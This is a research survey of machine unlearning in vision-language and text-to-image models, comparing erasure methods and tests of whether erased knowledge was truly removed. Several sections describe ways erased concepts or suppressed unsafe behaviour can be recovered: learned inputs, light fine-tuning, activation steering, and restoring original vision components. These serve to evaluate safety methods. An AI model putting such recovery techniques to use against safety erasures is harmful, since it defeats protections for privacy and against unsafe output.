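A vision-language model can recall the same fact from a photograph or a name, so an erasure method may prevent recall from one but not the other. Researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw. According to *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), some want the model to forget both a person's appearance and the facts about them, while others want it to forget only the appearance and still answer questions that give the person's name.

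To see which of these has happened, researchers ask the model about the same fact twice, once with a photograph and once by name. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result association removal if the model fails only with the photograph, and concept removal if it fails both times. Both terms describe the model's answers, so neither result shows that the information has left the hidden states.

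### Training only the visual part

To answer a question about a photographed person, a model first has to identify the person and then retrieve the facts it has stored about them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that place identification mainly in the vision encoder and projector, and retrieval in the language model. Their method, Visual Knowledge Distillation (VKD), therefore freezes the language model and trains only feed-forward layers in the visual part. Leaving out a mask explained below, its loss is

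$$L = -\alpha L^{f}_{\mathrm{img}} + L^{f}_{\mathrm{txt}} + L^{r}_{\mathrm{img}} + L^{r}_{\mathrm{txt}} + \beta\,\lVert v_\theta - v_0 \rVert_2^2.$$

The first four terms are ordinary training losses on the answers, computed for the forget set ($f$) and the retain set ($r$), each with images and with text alone. The minus sign makes the model worse at image questions about the forget set. In the last term, $v_\theta$ is the visual part's output for a retain-set image, and $v_0$ is the same output from the original model. Wang and colleagues added this term because the other losses reach the visual part only through the whole frozen language model, which they argue weakens the training signal.

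Before training, VKD prunes neurons in the vision encoder that are much more active for forget-set images than for everything the model should keep. The mask then limits the updates to weights that matter more for forgetting than for preserving. The table shows accuracy on the invented profiles of MLLMU-Bench. MMUnlearner, an earlier method, also targets visual knowledge but updates the language model too.

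| | Forget, with image | Forget, text only | Retain, with image | Retain, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 45.8% | 38.4% | 45.2% | 37.5% |
| MANU | 41.6% | 33.6% | 43.2% | 32.1% |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| VKD | 29.8% | 35.8% | 45.0% | 36.1% |
| VKD without distillation | 33.2% | 33.4% | 39.1% | 36.1% |
| VKD without mask | 30.8% | 30.6% | 40.7% | 34.9% |
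| VKD without either | 15.8% | 24.0% | 20.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 55.2% | 55.0% | 56.0% | 58.6% |
| VKD | 42.8% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

VKD comes close to pure association removal, although its lead over MMUnlearner is small. Wang and colleagues' claim that distillation helps the model forget holds only when the mask is in place. Adding distillation then lowers forget-set accuracy from 33.2% to 29.8%, but without the mask it raises accuracy from 15.8% to 30.8%.

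Text-only accuracy fell from 38.4% to 24.0% in the simplest version, which is puzzling because a question without an image never passes through the vision encoder or the projector. If the language model is frozen, the two text terms in the loss are constants and text-only accuracy shouldn't change. Either the text-only tests still sent some image through the trained layers, or something in the language model changed as well.

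The researchers also tried to restore the lost link by fine-tuning on a fifth of the forgotten images. VKD's accuracy on image questions rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%, while MMUnlearner's rose from 29.1% to 37.4%. This suggests that the visual link is hard to rebuild from a few examples, but the language model still held the facts.

### Giving the forgotten images somewhere to go

VKD's distillation term says where retain-set images should stay but not where forget-set images should move. In a follow-up, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, add a target for the forget set. They again freeze the language model. Let $z$ be the average of an image's tokens as they leave the visual part, $z_0$ the same average in the original model, and $Q$ a list of the original model's averages from earlier training steps. The first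 part of the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{push}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{k \in Q} e^{\cos(z, k)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z, z_0)/\tau} + \sum_{k \in Q} e^{\cos(z, k)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed temperature. It falls as $z$ becomes less like its own original and more like the stored averages. The second part, $L_{\mathrm{pull}} = 1 - \cos(z, p)$, draws $z$ towards $p$, the mean of the retain-set images in the current batch. RMU also sends forget-set states to a common point, but its point is random, whereas $p$ lies among images that the language model already knows how to handle. Two further losses keep retain-set tokens near their old values and train the model on the right retain-set answers.

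Wang and colleagues report that the contrastive loss balances forgetting and retention much better than a loss that only increases the squared distance between $z$ and $z_0$. They also find that pushing the images away without a target direction can severely harm retained knowledge.

Individual tokens can keep the concept because the push and pull depend only on the average. The three tokens in the running example, $(3, 4)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, have the average $(1.33, 1.67)$. Subtracting $(1.33, 0)$ from each one leaves the average with no component along the concept direction. But the differences between the tokens don't change, so a reader could still tell which patch showed the concept most strongly. The loss allows this outcome but doesn't force it.

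The null-space constraint protects retained knowledge through the weights. For each layer, the researchers collect the retain-set inputs $x$, compute their covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum x x^\top$ (without subtracting the mean), and take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These are the directions that retained images hardly use. They become the rows of a fixed matrix $A$, and training changes only a second matrix $B$:

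$$W' x = W x + B A x.$$

For retain-set inputs, $Ax$ is close to zero, so the layer's output barely changes whatever $B$ is. MLLMEraser's gate relies on the same idea at run time. Both methods need the forget set to use directions that the retain set doesn't, which is a hard condition to meet when both sets consist of faces.

### Rewarding a vaguer description

*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents hallucination-free reinforcement unlearning (HFRU), which trains only the vision encoder and tries to control what the model says instead of the forgotten word. For example, a model trained to forget dogs should call a dog "an animal", not "a rabbit".

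The first stage breaks the link between image and word. The researchers let the original model caption each forget-set image, replace "dog" with a random retain-set word such as "rabbit", and train the encoder on the altered caption. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers for each image, and each answer $y$ gets the reward

$$R(y) = -\lambda_1 \cdot (\text{mentions of the target or a synonym}) + \lambda_2 \cdot [\text{a broader term appears}].$$

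Training then favours each answer in proportion to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. Suppose $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ and the model answers "a dog", "a rabbit" and "an animal". The rewards are −1, 0 and 1, which standardise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Without the second term, the rewards would be −1, 0 and 0, which standardise to −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, so training would favour "a rabbit" as strongly as "an animal".

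Jia and colleagues tested HFRU on PACS, a set of object pictures, and on ten people from VGGFace2, a collection of faces. The forgetting score is the share of answers that avoid the target and its synonyms. They report average forgetting and retention rates above 98%, with almost no hallucinated objects.

The HFRU paper also proves that, on the forget set, a model trained with the reward for broader terms hallucinates less than one trained only with the penalty for the right name. The proof assumes ideal training and a model that starts out giving broader terms some probability. Part of the hallucination that this reward prevents may come from HFRU's first stage, which teaches the model to give wrong names. Penalising only the right name does not discourage those wrong names.

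Jia and colleagues argue that training the encoder removes a concept more deeply than training the language model, which may only learn to avoid a word. Their objective doesn't guarantee this. Like the answer-only losses described earlier, its rewards depend only on words, so the encoder could still represent dogs differently from other animals. The researchers also turned final-layer hidden states back into pictures, and the forgotten content looked different after HFRU. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few examples and a layer close to the output. The reward for retained images is also loose. As published, it gives full marks if any retain-set word appears, even one that doesn't match the picture.

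### Targeting the link itself

MultiDelete, described earlier, aims to make a matching image and text behave like a random pair. A newer method, Visual-Keyed Counterfactual Rebinding (VKCR), has a similar aim for models that write out their reasoning. In *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) find the first point in the reasoning where the private fact or an invented substitute appears. They then train the model to make that continuation less likely and a continuation without the claim more likely. They limit the side effects by using low-rank weight updates confined to directions that respond to the forget-set images.

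VKCR reduced leakage of the private fact from 50.3% to 7.4% on a version of CLEAR with added reasoning. The researchers repeated the test with the wrong picture and with a blank one.

| Picture shown | Leakage before | Leakage after |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 50.3% | 7.4% |
| Another image | 22.5% | 19.0% |
| Blank | 15.5% | 13.2% |

Li and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the edit is specific to the target image. But if the edit had only removed the link between the image and the fact, the model should have leaked the fact about as much with that image as with an unrelated one. It leaked less than it did even with a blank image. The edited model seems to detect the target image and suppress the fact, which is closer to a learned refusal than to a missing link. Li and colleagues describe their notion of association as behavioural and don't claim to have erased an internal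 pathway.

*VL-Eraser*, a 2026 method, starts from the opposite concern. Its analysis suggests that ordinary unlearning disrupts the alignment between images and text and therefore forgets incompletely. The method first transfers the unwanted knowledge into a low-rank adapter and then deletes the adapter. This works only if the first step moves the knowledge out of the original weights, because if it only copies the knowledge, the original remains after the adapter is deleted.

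### GEMMU: nine methods on real knowledge

Most of these results come from tests on invented people whom the researchers had just taught to the model, and many benchmarks test forgetting on the same images that the method trained on. Chew and colleagues built GEMMU to avoid both problems. It covers 139 concepts that the models already knew from pretraining, including real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each concept has five training images and ten test images, and the test questions use new wording. Separate test examples matter more for images than for text, because Tokyo Tower looks different in every photograph while a password is always the same string. In the example they plot, the gap between training and test results was much larger for image questions than for text-only ones.

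They also tuned each method's settings separately, using only the training data. Six of the nine methods are gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, refusal training, RMU and MANU. Of the other three, KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retain-set predictions. LLMU adds training on unrelated replies. SCRUB pushes the forget-set predictions away from those of a frozen copy of the model and keeps the retain-set predictions close to them. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's test accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The last column gives Chew and colleagues' label, which also reflects results for LLaVA and two other question types.

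| Method | Forget, with image | Forget, text only | Retain, with image | Retain, text only | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.82% | 86.32% | 86.69% | 85.25% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 67.76% | 65.97% | 64.83% | 67.90% | Concept |
| Gradient difference | 13.91% | 31.10% | 56.70% | 68.09% | Concept |
| SCRUB | 3.07% | 41.22% | 84.11% | 87.04% | Association |
| KL Min | 88.81% | 86.10% | 86.76% | 85.12% | Inconsistent |
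| NPO | 68.63% | 66.17% | 65.44% | 68.37% | Concept |
| Refusal training | 65.17% | 86.38% | 53.84% | 90.43% | Association |
| LLMU | 86.17% | 83.76% | 84.78% | 83.94% | Concept |
| RMU | 2.48% | 83.91% | 84.34% | 85.28% | Association |
| MANU | 49.65% | 35.62% | 76.31% | 65.08% | Concept |

RMU is the clearest case of association removal. It cut accuracy on image questions from 88.82% to 2.48%, while accuracy on text-only questions about the same concepts fell only from 86.32% to 83.91%. On LLaVA, image accuracy fell from 74.86% to 4.54% and text-only accuracy from 79.89% to 74.11%.

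Chew and colleagues' results suggest that RMU's misdirection breaks the step from recognising a pictured concept to answering the question, rather than recognition itself. They conclude that the model no longer recognises the concept but retains all its knowledge of it, and the data support the claim about knowledge better than the claim about recognition. Their published examples have four options, so a model that didn't recognise a landmark would be right by chance about a quarter of the time, but this model is right only 2.48% of the time. It also answers correctly for 84.34% of retained images. All the test photographs are new to it, so some part of the model must still distinguish forgotten landmarks from retained ones for its accuracy to differ this much.

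The label "concept" can also mislead. Gradient ascent and NPO get this label because scores fall in both forget-set columns, but scores in the retain-set columns fall by about as much. These methods made the model worse in general rather than removing a particular concept.

GEMMU's overall score subtracts forget-set performance from retain-set performance. The best methods by this score are gradient difference on LLaVA and SCRUB on Qwen, two of the oldest and simplest. The score may favour methods that train directly on the retain set. The retain-set test uses new images and wording but asks about the same facts, so a method can score well by teaching them. Refusal training raised LLaVA's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about retained images from 40.38% to 87.80%, a gain that retention can't explain. Even so, no method came close to solving the task. Gradient difference lost about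 a third of the original accuracy on retained images, and SCRUB left much of the text knowledge in place.

### How the learning rate changes the ranking

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Chew and colleagues ran RMU and KL Min on LLaVA at a rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU performed clearly better and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL Min performed better by a wide margin. A benchmark that uses one rate for every method could therefore favor either method, depending on the rate. In a test of refusal training on fruits, only the highest of the four rates they tried worked. The other three left accuracy on the forget set almost unchanged after eight epochs (passes through the data).

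Separate tuning doesn't fully solve the problem. KL Min hardly changed Qwen, but the search on that model stopped at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and selected that value, the highest it tried. On LLaVA, the search went up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and again selected the highest value. KL Min's seventh place on Qwen may therefore reflect the range of the search more than the method.

### Why recently taught facts fade faster

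GEMMU also includes 40 invented authors from CLEAR and 40 invented landmarks, which the models learned through fine-tuning. Under identical NPO settings, this fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch in both LLaVA and Qwen, while pretrained knowledge of real faces and landmarks declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller across all eight training-based methods, partly because some erased little knowledge and others severely damaged the model.

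Chew and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adds fairly isolated facts, which training in the reverse direction can undo. In the extreme case, a developer could restore the weights from before the fine-tuning and lose nothing the model knew at that point. On benchmarks such as CLEAR, however, the model also learned the profiles in its retain set from the same fine-tuning, so restoring the old weights would erase those too.

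For pretrained knowledge there is no earlier model to return to, and the researchers derive a minimum cost. Suppose that the score for the target concept has to fall by $\gamma$, and that it can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the space of weights. The weights then have to move by at least $\gamma / K$. Suppose also that moving them a distance $d$ lowers the score for other concepts by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^2 - \varepsilon_0 d$, where $\varepsilon_0$ allows for a little local improvement. If $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough, it follows that

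$$\text{loss of other knowledge} \ \ge\ \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0.$$

For example, with $K = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, $\mu = 4$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.2$, the loss is at least 0.4. This bound depends mainly on the second assumption, that every sufficiently large change to the weights harms other knowledge, whatever its direction. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. It is also incompatible with an exact null space, in which some changes leave retained knowledge untouched. The measured curves are better evidence than the proof is that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove.

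### Whether forgetting crosses from one modality to the other

GEMMU compares image and text questions after unlearning, and the UNLINK-VL benchmark also varies the form of the forget set. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, chose 250 real people, landmarks, films and other things that the models could identify by name and by picture. They trained the models to unlearn facts about these subjects from text alone or from text with images. They then asked each version about the subjects by name and by picture, using images not used in training.

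The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B when training updated all its weights. Each cell gives the fall in accuracy on the forget set, then the fall on the retain set, in percentage points. The original accuracies were between 80.8% and 85.1%.

| Method | Text → text | Text → image | Image → image | Image → text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.0 / 19.1 | 8.4 / 17.0 | 30.2 / 19.3 | 18.3 / 17.3 |
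| DPO | 26.2 / 10.7 | 6.8 / 7.9 | 26.6 / 10.0 | 16.7 / 8.5 |
| NPO | 35.3 / 14.9 | 11.6 / 11.9 | 37.4 / 14.7 | 22.2 / 12.5 |
| Refusal training | 32.2 / 12.2 | 10.0 / 9.1 | 33.8 / 10.9 | 20.8 / 9.9 |

Forgetting transfers better from images to text than from text to images. In the benchmark, text-only training with NPO reduced accuracy on forget-set questions by 41.5% of its original value when the questions were text and by 14.0% when they came with images, a transfer penalty of 27.4 points. Training with images reduced accuracy by 45.3% on questions with images and by 26.1% on text questions, a penalty of 19.2 points. Across the four methods, each tested with full training and with low-rank adapters, the penalty ranged from 15.9 to 27.4 points from text to images and from 6.4 to 19.2 points from images to text.

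The retain-set figures make the text-to-image result look even weaker. In three of the four rows, text-only unlearning lowered accuracy on image questions at least as much for the retain set as for the forget set, so most of what seems to transfer may be general damage. In the image-to-text direction, every method except gradient ascent lowered accuracy much more on the forget set than on the retain set.

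One of the benchmark's examples is Taylor Swift's birthplace, West Reading in Pennsylvania. After text-only training with DPO, the model answered "I do not know" when the question named her but "West Reading" when it was shown her picture. The language model must still have contained the fact to answer from the picture, so text-only unlearning had only blocked access to it through her name.

Much of the knowledge was also still accessible when the questions changed but the modality didn't. After NPO training with images, accuracy on image questions fell from 82.6% to 45.2%, but on reworded versions it fell only from 79.4% to 53.8%. Accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as recalling a fact about the person's birthplace, fell from 66.9% to 50.7%. Across all methods and directions, accuracy stayed between 53.8% and 77.0% on the reworded questions and between 50.7% and 65.2%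 on the two-step ones.

### When text-only training transfers well

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, report the opposite asymmetry. They trained three models to stop answering harmful requests by combining gradient ascent on harmful answers with training on refusals. After text-only training, a safety classifier judged fewer than 0.5% of the answers to harmful images unsafe. After training on images, LLaVA still gave unsafe answers to ten of 72 text-only prompts (13.9%), IDEFICS to seven (9.7%) and InstructBLIP to two (2.8%). These counts are small, so the differences between models are uncertain.

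The two studies probably disagree because they measure different things. UNLINK-VL tests whether a model loses a particular fact, while Balaji and colleagues test whether it complies with a kind of request. Refusal is a general behaviour that can spread to new inputs without the model losing any fact. Their test images also contain harmful requests written out as text, so a model that can read them receives much the same request as in the text prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether forgetting a name carries over to a face. Other images of written requests did bring back much of the suppressed behaviour, which again suggests a learned refusal.

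To improve transfer from images to text, the researchers used a small set of text prompts to estimate which parts of the model most affect its behaviour on text, and trained only those parts. Unsafe answers fell to 1.4% in LLaVA and to zero in the other two models. But LLaVA's attack success rate rose from 40.3% to 43.1% on a cruder measure, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The researchers attribute this rise to incoherent answers that are neither refusals nor harmful.

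### Which kind of erasure a request calls for

Association removal is a success when a person wants a model to stop identifying them in photographs, and RMU's result on Qwen is close to ideal for that purpose. The same result is a failure if the person wants the model to forget their home address, since anyone who knows their name can still ask for it. GEMMU's ranking fits the second case because it counts surviving text knowledge against a method, which puts RMU fourth on Qwen. If the ranking counted that knowledge in a method's favour, with the same weight, RMU would be first.

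Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to erase both visual and text knowledge can erase the visual knowledge first. The UNLINK-VL results suggest that the second step, erasing the text knowledge, should also include images, because a model trained only on text can still retrieve much of that knowledge when shown a picture.

Freezing the language model also creates a weakness in models with public weights. The unlearned model differs from the original only in its vision encoder and projector, so anyone who has the original two components can restore the original model exactly by putting them back.

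## Erasing a concept from text-to-image models

Erasure from a text-to-image model targets something the model can draw, such as an artist's style, a logo or a naked body. Researchers have studied in detail whether erasure removes the concept from the model or only stops the prompt from guiding the model towards it.

### How a prompt guides a diffusion model

Most of this research uses diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image and removes part of it, and after about 50 steps a picture remains. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.)

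The prompt comes in through cross-attention. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector $c$, and each cross-attention layer computes a key and a value from it:

$$k = W_k c, \qquad v = W_v c.$$

The queries come from the unfinished image. Each region compares its query with all the keys and receives a weighted average of the values, so a region that is turning into a horse mostly receives the value for "horse". The other layers determine what a horse looks like.

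### Editing the cross-attention weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only $W_k$ and $W_v$. Their method, UCE, takes a list $E$ of concepts to erase and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. For each old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$, it finds the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E}\lVert W c_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\rVert_2^2.$$

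The target $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_i^*$ is the old output for a replacement concept $c_i^*$. For an artist's name, the replacement can be the word "art". For nudity, it is an empty prompt. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

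The edit needs no training and takes less than a minute. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an extra term that guarantees the second bracket has an inverse, and develops a version of the edit that makes the new matrix sparse.

Since every target has the form $W^{\text{old}} c_i^*$, the solution can also be written as $W = W^{\text{old}}A$, where $A$ depends only on the text vectors. UCE therefore has the same effect as changing the text vectors before the old matrices process them. Suppose that an artist's name has the vector $(1, 0)$ and "art" has $(0, 1)$. The developer wants to preserve "art" and a similar artist at $(0.5, 0)$. The formula gives

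$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The erased name moves to $(0.2, 0.8)$, most of the way to "art", which stays where it was. The similar artist is on the preserve list but still moves from $(0.5, 0)$ to $(0.1, 0.4)$, because both artists lie in the same direction.

This $A$ is invertible, so some other text vector still produces exactly the keys and values that the artist's name used to produce. The text encoder may not be able to output that vector, but the layers that generate the style haven't changed.

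UCE works well on ordinary prompts. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. An image classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of pictures before the edit and 2.6% after it. Accuracy on the other nine objects rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. With ESD-u, which fine-tunes the layers outside cross-attention, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, and accuracy on the other objects fell to 63.2%.

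UCE could also erase 100 artists at once with little damage. Erasing 500 lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, from 31.32 to 21.06.

### ActErase: replacing activations during generation

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces activations in the feed-forward layers during image generation and leaves the weights unchanged. A language model first writes ten prompts that contain the unwanted concept, then rewords each one to remove it. The diffusion model processes both versions, and ActErase records the activations $x_t$ for the prompt with the concept (the target) and $x_s$ for the reworded prompt (the source). It averages the source activations over all denoising steps to get $x_{\text{avg}}$.

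The next step selects which activations to replace. ActErase computes importance scores $I_t$ and $I_s$ from the activations and the layer's weights, and builds a mask of zeros and ones:

$$M = (I_s \ge \tau) \wedge (I_s < I_t).$$

The second condition picks out activations that matter more when the concept is present. During generation, the layer then uses

$$x_p = M \odot x_{\text{avg}} + (1 - M) \odot x_t,$$

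where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the current activations are $(6, 2, 1)$, the stored averages are $(1, 2, 4)$ and the mask selects only the first entry, the result is $(1, 2, 1)$. The replaced entry no longer depends on the prompt, so it can't carry information about the concept, but the other entries still can.

Under the published formula, a higher threshold $\tau$ selects fewer activations, but Sun and colleagues write that it selects more, and their results for nudity fit that description. FID in this table measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

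| Setting | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 17.00 | 31.38 |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 1.9% | 16.65 | 30.42 |
| $\tau = 0.02$ | 0.69% | 36.73 | 28.98 |
| $\tau = 0.03$ | 0.42% | 55.09 | 27.61 |
| No mask | 0.0% | 84.57 | 25.75 |

Image quality is preserved only when the mask is used at its lowest threshold. At that setting, ActErase reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for 4,703 prompts from 665 to 6. UCE left 182, and replacing activations in cross-attention instead, with the same settings, left 206. ActErase also lowered detection rates in two newer models, from 7.04% to 0.43% in SDXL and from 7.14% to 0.34% in Stable Diffusion 3.

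The edited model preserved other concepts less well than the main results suggest. Erasing any one of the four objects that Sun and colleagues discuss in most detail left the model with 78% to 85% of its original accuracy on other objects. For the six objects that appear only in the appendix, the average was 61%, and erasing cassette players left 39%. Erasing several kinds of harmful content together almost stopped the model from drawing people.

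The evidence on robustness is limited to attacks through prompts. ActErase had the lowest average attack success rate across seven sets of test prompts, 0.60%, compared with 1.25% for the next best method. One of the seven figures, 0.06%, looks like an error. Judging by the other methods' results, that set has only about 100 prompts, too few to produce such a small percentage. If the figure is a fraction and means 6%, the average rises to about 1.4% and ActErase drops to third place.

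### Avoidance or removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) proposes two ways an erasure method could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the model is now unlikely to produce it and draws something close to it instead.

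The researchers used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested whether the concepts came back. They searched for inputs that would bring out the concept, and they gave the model visual context, such as a picture with a missing part or an unfinished image from the original model. They also added random noise during generation and tracked what the model generated as the erasure became stronger.

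The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept. "Learned input" is the stronger of the two input searches, and "completion" means the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned input | Completion | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
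| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u fit the description of avoidance. ESD-x fine-tunes only cross-attention, which is also where UCE intervenes. UCE's high recovery rate is expected from its formula, which redirects the text vectors and leaves the rest of the network intact.

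Gradient ascent, which directly lowers the likelihood of the concept, is the clearest case of removal, but it also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A generally weakened model would do worse on every recovery test, so some of the apparent removal may just be damage. Damage can't explain all of it, because the model still drew unrelated concepts correctly in 52.2% of cases but the erased one in only 0.6%, even with a learned input.

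Other methods gave mixed results. The task-vector method fine-tunes a model to draw the concept more often and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The edited model resisted learned inputs, but it still filled in a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* when shown part of the painting. Models edited with STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts, or RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit, often produced the concept when they continued an unfinished image. The original model had started that image, which already contained some information about the concept, so part of the recovery comes from the original model.

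The fourth test also supported the distinction. As the erasure became stronger, gradient ascent and the task vector tended to produce one consistent replacement for the concept, while ESD-u and ESD-x produced more varied pictures. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this test can mislead, because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. Their two mechanisms describe behaviour usefully, but the mixed cases suggest that they are ends of a range.

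### How much later recovery tests prove

Later studies also recovered erased concepts. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts erased with UCE and ESD returned with high visual quality after light fine-tuning. None of the five erasure methods tested in the *EMMA* benchmark (2025) fully eliminated a concept, and erased concepts often reappeared when a prompt described them without naming them.

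A test can sometimes recover a concept that the model no longer holds, because the test itself may supply the missing information. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, tested whether edited models could reproduce a given picture of the erased concept without any text. Even an untrained network with random weights could sometimes do so. They then restricted the test to generation paths that behave like ordinary diffusion, and report that it still recovered concepts after twelve erasure methods. The restriction makes the result more convincing, though the test still starts from a picture of the erased concept.

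Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, intervened in the hidden activations instead. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to a concept in the original model but respond less after erasure. They then added a fixed direction, built from the original model's values for those features, to the edited model's activations. Across six erasure methods and 13 concepts, the erased concept returned in 40 of the 67 cases they could test. It returned in 26 of 28 cases for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

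The figure of 40 is generous because it counts a case if either of two versions of the test succeeded, and because the researchers had already used the test images to make some design choices. When they fixed the settings in advance and generated new pictures after erasing cats with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with 76% in the earlier experiment. It found none when they added random directions. In a separate sample, human raters found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for random directions. The effect therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

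Shi and colleagues don't determine how much information the edited model retains. The direction they add comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. As in the bird experiment by Jang and colleagues, recovering the concept shows only that the later layers can still use the signal. The edited model may no longer produce that signal by itself.

### What carries over to models that answer questions

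UCE's mathematics applies to any linear layer, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) treats the method as suitable for any model with linear cross-attention projections. Models like LLaVA have no separate cross-attention, and their image and text tokens share key and value matrices. UCE could still edit those matrices, but it would need a list of vectors for the concept. A person's name gives a short list, but every photograph of that person produces different image tokens, so an edit based on the name would probably miss many of those tokens.

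ActErase should be easier to adapt because both kinds of model have feed-forward layers. Sun and colleagues tried a mask based on the scores from MANU, the pruning method for vision-language models. It worked almost as well as their own mask, with an attack success rate of 2.5% compared with 1.9%. But a model that answers questions has no denoising steps over which to average the replacement activations. A developer would have to store these activations for text tokens whose number and order change with every question.

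The distinction between avoidance and removal also applies to question-answering models. RMU blocked Qwen's answers about pictured concepts but left the facts accessible by name, much as UCE stops a name from producing a picture but leaves the model able to draw it. However, a diffusion model that can still draw a face has kept detailed information about its appearance, while a question-answering model may have kept only enough to recognise the face, or a fact such as an address that no picture would reveal. The tests that continue an unfinished image or add noise between steps have no direct equivalent in a question-answering model.

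Some newer models both draw pictures and answer questions about them. One of these, BAGEL, uses only a shared set of weights to answer questions but also uses a separate set to draw, according to *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026). An edit to the separate set could therefore stop BAGEL from drawing a person without affecting its ability to recognise that person in a photograph. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) describes Janus-Pro as having one shared language model but separate encoders for understanding and generating images. An edit to the shared language model could affect both abilities, though not necessarily equally. *EAR* (2025) proposes an erasure method for models that generate images token by token, and notes that few such methods exist.

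## Testing whether information was removed or only suppressed

An unlearned model may still contain information that it no longer gives. To check, researchers ask it new questions, train probes on its hidden states, compare it with retrained models, or measure how quickly it relearns the information. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and text-only language models. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) provides the main evidence from vision-language models.

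### Checking that there was something to forget

Every test gives a false pass if the model never learned the target. Khan and colleagues therefore apply a memorisation gate before they interpret any unlearning score. They train one model on all the data and a reference model on the retain set alone, and require the first to score at least 0.15 higher on memorisation of the forget set. MLLMU-Bench, the set of invented profiles used to test MLLMEraser, MANU and several other methods, failed with a gap of 0.13 under Khan and colleagues' training recipe.

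That is a narrow failure, and a different recipe might pass. But a small gap also changes how to interpret a low score. If the original model is only 13 percentage points more accurate than a reference model that never saw the profiles, an unlearning method that lowers its accuracy by 30 points leaves it 17 points below the reference.

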